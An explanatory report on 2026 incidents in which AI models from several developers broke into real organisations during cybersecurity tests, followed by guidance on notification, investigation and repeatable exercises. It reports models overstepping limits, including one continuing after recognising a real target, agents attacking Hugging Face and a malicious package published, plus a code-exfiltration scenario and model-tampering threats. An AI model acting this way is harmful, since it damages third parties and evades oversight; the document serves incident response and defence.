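Irregular, a security start-up, builds simulated networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all used it. In 2026 a model from each company attacked real organisations during one of Irregular's tests.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. For most of each run, the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the simulation. The newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but the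 oldest carried on.

Exercise planners label their injects to avoid confusion. In these incidents, the players mistook real companies for fictional ones, and nobody was watching closely enough to correct them. Either firm could have found the open internet connection by trying to load a public web page from the test machine. Anthropic accepts that careful checks beforehand or live log monitoring might have prevented the incidents.

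The most serious of the Anthropic incidents arose because a fictional business in a test had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers invented the business for the models to attack, without realising the name was in use. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but this website was little known. Several customers used the same scenario, and in a small number of runs their models targeted the real site.

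OpenAI was one of those customers, and its model compromised a website that shared a name with the target, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Meta's case became public on 5 August, when the company confirmed it to reporters (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". By early October, Google had also confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes.

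Anthropic was less inclined to blame the contractor and decided to plan its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone." This approach is more useful because a developer that relies entirely on a contractor to isolate its tests can't tell when the contractor has made a mistake, and the contractor may assume that the developer has checked.

The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 100 of those transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one of the six. Automatic monitoring is difficult too, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and the monitor has to distinguish the attacks aimed at the wrong target. Irregular adds that developers usually want results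 within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read the logs before the next test.

#### Should a test have internet access at all?

Closing every connection would be safest, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use it. A model that can't look anything up may seem less dangerous than it is. Other red-team exercises settle the same conflict between safety and realism in their rules of engagement.

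Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the company's Mythos 5 model live internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The Record reported that real software developers were among those affected. The institute disclosed this on 4 August. The incident did not involve Irregular or a misconfigured machine, so better configuration alone would not have prevented it.

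Before a test with a live connection, the developer and the tester could agree on which outside systems the model may contact, who watches it and who can cut the connection. They would also need to decide who calls the owner if the model touches a system it wasn't supposed to. Red teams that attack banks have a control team for this purpose. It works because its members know an attack is under way, whereas neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

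### Telling the victims, and everyone else

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began its search and stopped all its hacking tests. It had identified the three incidents by Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

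Three days is fairly quick, although a weekend is a long time for an organisation with compromised passwords. The longer delay came before anyone looked for the incidents. The earliest of the three dates from April, so at least 88 days passed before Anthropic told the victims. Hugging Face had skilled security staff and caught its intruders within days. A small company with weak passwords is much less likely to do that, so it depends on the developer to notice the intrusion and reach someone at the company.

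The Australian government waited about as long to learn of a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the access, and how much passed after someone knew but hadn't yet told the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first part of the delay, while shortening the second would require a named government contact and a rule about when to call. Either way, an organisation that hears after 12 weeks may already have deleted the logs it needs.

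Even a developer that responds quickly may not know everyone it has to notify. During its review, OpenAI found that its agents had used accounts on four other online services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. It said on 28 July that it would keep notifying the owners as it found them. One of Anthropic's models published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. The model had not chosen any of those systems, so Anthropic could not have learned from its instructions whom to warn. In an exercise, the planners could reveal the victims one at a time, including some after the developer thinks it has finished.

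#### Who warns the other customers?

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), describing Irregular's position, suggested that a contractor working for several developers can spread one mistake to all of them. Such a contractor is also best placed to warn them. Once Irregular knew that one customer's model had attacked a real website, it could have told every other customer that used the scenario to search their own records. Irregular reports that it disabled the test, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. It does not say when it warned each customer.

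The public heard about the cases one by one. Anthropic published its account on 30 July and Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after The Information had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Google's case became public weeks later, although the test took place in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected. It later said it had waited to publish its own account until "all relevant customers" had made statements. Google had not spoken publicly by then, and it is unclear whether Irregular knew about that case or considered it a separate problem.

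Irregular had an understandable reason to wait, since a tester that reveals its customers' secrets would lose business. But outsiders could not tell whether there was one fault or several. Security experts complained that Irregular's account added nothing to what its customers had disclosed and gave no total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A contract could settle this in advance by allowing the tester to warn other customers of a fault without naming the customer that found it. There is a precedent in the power industry, where E-ISAC handles warnings from competing utilities.

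A private warning under the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement might also have reached Meta and Google before the news did. It would not have helped the owner of the website that several models attacked, who needed to hear directly from whoever found out first.

Still, disclosure did some good. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic might otherwise have kept running the faulty test. In its own announcement, Anthropic asked other developers to look for such cases too.

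### Investigating together

The two companies in the Hugging Face incident cooperated well once they knew what had happened. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review and worked with its staff on the forensic investigation. People on both sides could then use the attackers' and the victim's records, much as red and blue teams compare notes after a test on a bank. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the break-in.

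METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour separately. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days in all at OpenAI's offices and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face. The attack was much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

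OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. Readers can't check this themselves, though a statement from the investigators is better than one from OpenAI.

Six days was enough time for only a first account. METR has since argued that an independent investigation should also examine whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The visit to OpenAI concentrated on one week in July, so it could do little to explain why warnings from late May went no further. The handling of those warnings is the most useful part of the case for learning about incident response, but the public account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

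In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Fifteen state attorneys general had already written to the company asking for further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out, according to CyberScoop. The company sets the limits of a voluntary investigation, but a state's lawyers can demand documents. Their involvement may also make the company's staff more careful about what they tell the voluntary investigators.

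Anthropic gave METR more time, under an agreement that runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides wish, according to Anthropic's announcement of 9 September. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The interviews could matter most, because a transcript shows what Claude did but not who was supposed to read it.

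Irregular has also concluded that developers and testers should agree, before an incident occurs, on how they will share model transcripts. Transcripts can contain a developer's secrets and a victim's passwords, so lawyers who first discuss sharing them during an emergency are likely to refuse. The companies could try out the agreement with a transcript from a harmless test.

In August, before the METR investigation had properly begun, Anthropic was gathering records to give to METR and found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

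## How can an exercise be repeated so that its results can be compared?

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their procedures after the incidents of 2026. An exercise could show whether OpenAI's staff meet the new 30-minute limit for severe alerts, and another a year later could show whether they have become faster. But the two results would be hard to compare if the planners had changed the scenario, the scoring and half the team in between. An exercise is repeatable if planners have documented it well enough to run it again under comparable conditions.

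### What to keep and what to change

The objectives, scoring rules and players' starting information need to stay the same each time the exercise is run. In the invented hospital incident, the developer's engineer starts with a single alert about unusual network traffic. If next year's alert includes the supplier's name, the engineer will phone the supplier sooner even though the procedure is no better. Changes to the session length, the number of people on duty or the help that controllers may give can distort the result in the same way.

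Planners should change the surface details so that returning players don't recognise the story. The dialysis supplier could become a courier for a blood bank, and the alert could arrive after 40 minutes instead of ten. Planners should also change the hidden fault, which is the problem players will run into unless they check for it. One year, the supplier's phone number on file could be dead. The next year, the number could work but reach someone with no authority to take the server offline, so a team that had only learned to update the number would still get stuck.

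Some faults are harder than others, so a better score in a later exercise may mean only that its version was easier. Before the first exercise, the planners can write several versions, try them on people who will not take part, and drop any that are much too easy or too hard. If the developer has several shifts, half of them can start with version A and half with version B, then swap the following year. If both halves improve, the cause cannot be that one version was easier.

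Small exercises are the best suited to being repeated and compared. The Cabinet Office describes drills that a trained team runs regularly from a template, with one or two changes to the scenario but the same aims and method each time. These drills are often graded pass or fail.

The scenario also has to be hard enough, because a team that succeeds at everything in the first year cannot show any improvement in the second. Rouse and Parker argue in *Crisis exercises* that too many exercises stay within what the organisation can already do, which virtually guarantees success. Both advise organisations on emergencies for a living, so they have an interest in selling better exercises.

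Repeating a scenario for too long is risky because the threat may change. Before 2020 the UK tested its pandemic plans in exercises called Winter Willow and Cygnus. A parliamentary report that Rouse and Parker quote found that neither "squarely" addressed a disease like covid-19. An AI developer could keep one part of each exercise the same so that results can be compared, and use the rest for threats it hasn't tried before.

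### Timing the response

Three of the most useful measures are times. For the hospital incident, the planners could define them like this:

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to detection** | The agent first logs in to the supplier's server | Someone at the developer opens an incident record |
| **Time to notification** | The agent first logs in to the supplier's server | A person at the supplier with authority to act confirms the message |
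| **Time to containment** | The agent first logs in to the supplier's server | Exercise control confirms that the agent can no longer reach the server |

Suppose the agent logs in at 2:00 a.m. The developer opens a record at 2:25, stops the agent at 2:40 and reaches the right person at the supplier at 3:10. Detection took 25 minutes, containment 40 and notification 70. All three times are measured from the login, so a team can't look quick by noticing the problem late and then hurrying. The 45-minute gap between detection and notification suggests a problem with the contact list or the decision to call. The public dates in the Medicare case don't allow this gap to be calculated.

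The time to notification also depends on the partner. If the supplier's night administrator doesn't pick up, the developer's result gets worse. The scorers should therefore record both when the developer first tried to call and when it got through.

If the team never reaches the supplier, the scorers should record that it had made no contact by the end of the exercise. Leaving such failures out of the average would make the team look faster than it was. The planners should also include some harmless injects, such as an odd but legitimate login, because otherwise a team could score well by reporting every event as an incident.

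The fourth measure is the share of required actions that the team completes. The planners list these actions in advance, such as saving the agent's command log, warning the hospitals and cancelling the leaked password. A team that completes nine out of ten but leaves the agent running has still failed, so the list should mark which actions are essential. Inspectors at nuclear plants similarly check whether the mock attackers could have destroyed a complete target set.

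### Is nine out of ten better than six out of ten?

Suppose a team notifies its partner on time in 6 of 10 injects one year and in 9 of 10 the next. The planners can use Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, to judge whether the improvement could be due to chance.

The test assumes that the team did not change and calculates how often chance alone would divide its 15 successes in 20 injects so unevenly between the two years. There are 15,504 ways to choose which 15 injects succeed, and in 4,704 of them one year has at least three more successes than the other. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.30, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the team had not improved.

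Researchers commonly want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. With only ten injects a year, this team could not have reached that level from its first-year score, since even ten successes in the second year would give a p-value of about 0.09. With 30 injects a year, the same percentages (18 successes, then 27) would give about 0.015.

The evidence is weaker still because the test treats each inject as an independent trial. Injects in one exercise share the same players, phones and contact list, so one wrong number or one excellent engineer can change the results of several injects. If the results of any two injects have a correlation of 0.2, the ten injects provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The standard formula for this divides 10 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8.

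Adding more injects to the same afternoon doesn't help much, since they would involve the same players and phones. It would be better to give one or two injects to each of many shifts on different days. Planners should also compare the times in minutes, which contain more information than a pass or fail.

The team may still have improved, because a real improvement can easily go undetected in such a small test. The developer can report both counts, acknowledge that they are weak evidence, and still fix whatever caused the one late call in the second year.

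### Scorers, players and models

Two scorers may disagree about whether a vague phone message counts as notifying the supplier. Each should use the recordings and logs to score the exercise independently, and at least one should come from outside the developer. If possible, the scorers should not know which year's exercise they are scoring, because people who expect progress tend to give later exercises higher scores.

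The planners can then check how well the scorers agree. Suppose two scorers each pass 15 of 20 injects and give the same verdict on 16, which is 80% agreement. If each had picked 15 to pass at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so these scorers need clearer rules before anyone relies on their results.

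Repeat players also make results harder to compare, because people get faster at almost anything they have done before. Some of what they learn is useless outside an exercise, such as how the controllers tend to deliver bad news. A short practice session before scoring starts lets newcomers learn the format. The planners should also record how many exercises each player has done.

Newcomers should be included in the results, even if leaving them out would make the comparison neater, because an agent may well escape on a newcomer's first night on duty. Reporting newcomers and returning players separately is more informative. If only the returning players have improved, the benefit may disappear when they change jobs. If the newcomers do just as well, the written procedure is probably good.

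The AI system will usually have changed between exercises. A developer that installs a better monitor may detect the agent in 10 minutes instead of 25, even though the staff are no quicker. To test the staff separately, the planners can play every team the same recording of an agent's activity, with the same alerts at the same points. A second part of the exercise can test the whole system, using the current model and monitor.

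The recording will eventually become outdated, because newer agents may work faster or hide their activity better. When the planners replace it, they can run the old and new recordings in the same year to see how much harder the new one is.

Comparing results depends on good records. Each exercise needs a version number and a file containing the script, the scoring rules, and the injects as the controllers sent them, including any late changes. The file should also identify the model, its safeguards, the monitor and the contact list used. Without this file, a new exercise planner will have to guess why earlier conditions differed, for example why last year's team had ten extra minutes.

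### From a finding to a retest

A repeated exercise is most useful when it checks a particular fix. Under FEMA's exercise doctrine, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, organisers record areas for improvement and corrective actions in a combined after-action report and improvement plan.

The template keeps the problem separate from its solution. According to a copy in NDLTCA's *Session 23 Handout* (2023), the finding should state the gap without recommending anything. An analysis then explains the root cause. The corrective action goes in the improvement plan, which classifies it as planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercises.

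Working from finding to analysis to recommendation discourages people from jumping to the easiest repair. "The developer should update the supplier's phone number" is a recommendation, not a finding. The finding is that the engineer took 45 minutes to reach the supplier. The analysis may show that the number on file was for the day office and that nobody has the job of checking the list. A new number would solve the problem only until the supplier next changed its phones, whereas giving somebody that job might solve it for good.

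Each action then needs an owner and a deadline. In a shared exercise, fixing a problem may require an owner at each company. For example, the supplier's operations manager could provide a night phone number within two weeks, and the developer's head of incident response could arrange monthly test calls within a month. Neither can do the other's part, so if a single action were assigned to "both companies", probably nobody would take responsibility for it.

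Under the Department of the Interior's *Corrective Action Program*, once an official approves a recommendation, it goes into a tracking system and the responsible bureau has 90 days to submit an improvement plan with a timeline and the resources it expects to need. The repair itself can take much longer. In Tennessee, TEMA's *Corrective Action Program* calls for tracking and continual reports until each action is complete.

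A corrective action can be marked "complete" without anyone having tested it, so the cycle isn't finished until people try the task again. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* uses corrective actions from earlier events to help set priorities for later exercises. This is less strict than the rule for authorities near a nuclear plant, who must repeat a demonstration after a serious failure. For the hospital incident, the planners could phone the night number without warning a month after the repair, then include a different contact problem in the next exercise.

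In 2023, police in Cheshire, England, staged a car crash at night on an indoor ski slope, with volunteers and emergency services rescuing the casualties. The police uniforms soaked up water, and the ambulance crews didn't have enough head torches. Sergeant Rob Simpson, who created the exercise, ran it again in June 2024 with the police in new winter clothing. He reports in the UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning to Manage Lessons* (2024) that the officers' comfort and focus clearly improved.

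The clothing probably helped. But the second exercise was larger and had several new scenarios, and Simpson gives no measurements from either year. The exercise was a good test of the clothing, though it can't show how much the rescue itself had improved.

FEMA has learned that tracking alone doesn't persuade people to make changes. Mike Icardi, who directs its improvement programme, writes in the same issue that his staff try to measure each problem, for example by its cost or the delay it caused. Programmes are also more likely to act when a finding matches an existing priority or turns up in several audits. He accepts that no organisation can act on every finding. A finding such as "45 minutes late because of one phone number" would likewise be more useful to an AI developer than "communication needs improvement."

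### Why do the same lessons keep coming back?

Many organisations identify a weakness in an exercise and find it again years later. Demmar and Leigh examined 24 British exercises and incidents since 2005 in a 2020 study for the Emergency Planning College, the government's training centre for emergencies. Rouse and Parker report that the most common themes were communication and situational awareness, or people's understanding of what is happening around them. Both recurred over more than 13 years. Demmar and Leigh concluded that organisations were probably identifying some lessons repeatedly without learning them, including lessons about basic good practice.

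The college later reviewed a larger set of 456 lessons, drawn from 16 public reports covering 12 years, in the UK Resilience Lessons Digest's *Learning in Action*. The review's six themes again included the flow of information. The two reviews come from the same institution and may overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The themes are also very broad. Nearly any emergency involves some failure of communication, so finding one in 2005 and another in 2018 doesn't prove that anyone ignored the first. The first might have been a broken radio and the second an unread email. To show that a lesson went unlearned, a reviewer would need to find the same fault in the same organisation after it had a chance to fix the problem.

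The UK Resilience Lessons Digest studied public inquiry reports on the Manchester Arena bombing, the Grenfell Tower fire in London and the covid-19 pandemic, and found 62 references to trouble with managing lessons. About 35% concerned carrying out changes and 34% identifying the right lesson. In some cases, an exercise had revealed a weakness, nobody had properly fixed it, and it reappeared in the real emergency. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so these reports can't show how often organisations learn from exercises.

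Exercises can help one part of a response while mistakes recur in another. Health workers found their exercises useful on the night of the Manchester bombing, but the inquiry criticised how the emergency services worked together. It found a "significant failure" to make changes after earlier exercises, and that debriefs had missed problems which returned 12 months later.

People may support a rule and still find it hard to follow. Britain introduced principles for joint work by its emergency services in 2012, after an inquest into the 2005 London bombings. A decade later, Nikki Power and her colleagues at the University of Liverpool interviewed experienced commanders, who supported the principles but said that a lack of money, incompatible command structures and stress made them hard to follow. A developer whose staff agree with a new rule should still check whether they can carry it out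 during an incident at night.

Organizations also lose lessons when staff leave. The covid inquiry blamed inaction partly on rapid changes of personnel and the resulting loss of knowledge. AI developers could easily have the same problem, which is another reason to record why a procedure exists as well as what it requires.

### Turning a hazard analysis into scenarios

Planners who repeat an exercise every year need new faults, which they could draw from a developer's own hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines an AI agent that works inside a company and might smuggle out secret code. The method involves listing each action meant to keep the agent under control and working out how that action could become unsafe. Staff might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, or get its timing or duration wrong.

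One of those actions is shutting the agent down. In a scenario from the analysis, the security team detects an attempt to steal code but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important project. The research leaders resist the shutdown, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Everyone tells themselves that closer monitoring will be enough, but the agent still gets the code out.

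This could become an exercise with little extra work. Someone playing the research director asks for two more hours, and the scorers time how long the security team takes to stop the agent. The other versions of the same unsafe action can be used in later years. In one, the alert is false and a shutdown would be a mistake. In another, the danger has passed but nobody will allow the agent to restart. The objective stays the same each time, so the results are easier to compare.

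Such an analysis need not take much staff time. The paper cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Nobody has shown that exercises built this way teach people more. The hospital supplier would also not appear in this analysis, which treats the internet as outside the system. The paper suggests that a broader version could include regulators and computing providers, but even that would contain only the failures someone had thought of. The 2026 break-ins would be a good supplement, since few people would have imagined a test target that happened to share its name with a real website.

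### Government red teams, from pilot to compulsion

In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne proposed that the US government run periodic red-team exercises at companies developing the most advanced models. They are concerned about secret tampering, such as training a coding model to insert security flaws when it recognises American software.

Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work because few teams have all the necessary skills. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold the training data and models. Private firms such as Gray Swan, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would assume that somebody had already broken in, then try to corrupt a model. These firms would attack a copy of the training system, because damage to a real training run could cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are not sure a copy is realistic enough. They also do not know how to test attacks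 on the earliest stage of training, whose effects may disappear later.

Dividing the work makes it easier to find good attackers, but it leaves the step between the parts untested. An intruder who has entered the network still has to find the training data and change it without being noticed, and the defenders may have their best chance of stopping the attack then. An occasional combined exercise would test this step.

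The programme would begin with one or two volunteers, and two or three more companies could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. If each company had one test a year, officials would have to decide whether to make participation compulsory with only two results from each of the first volunteers and one from each of the others. Those results would be enough to tell whether the tests are safe and practical, but far too few to show that they improve security.

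There is still a reasonable case for compulsion, because the companies with the weakest security have the least reason to volunteer. But Banerjee and Aarne do not explain what would happen to a company that did badly, and a developer that feared losing a contract would have good reason to argue for an easy test.

Under their plan, results would be hard to compare over time. In the first round of attacks on the copied training systems, the red team would have every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would take these advantages away, which is a sensible way to find out how strong the defences need to be. But the defenders would probably catch more attacks each year even if they had learned nothing.

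The results would also be classified, and the participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. Some secrecy is necessary, but it would limit what outsiders could learn, as it did with Eligible Receiver 97, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a model. The proposal also includes a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share warnings. The White House's plan for such a centre concentrates on industries that use AI. A centre that covered both developers and those industries could pass a lesson from a developer's exercise to a hospital supplier.

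To measure progress, the programme could repeat one round each year under its original conditions, with the same access and time limit. The government could then publish the average time the defenders took to notice the attack. An average across several companies would give an attacker little help against any one of them.
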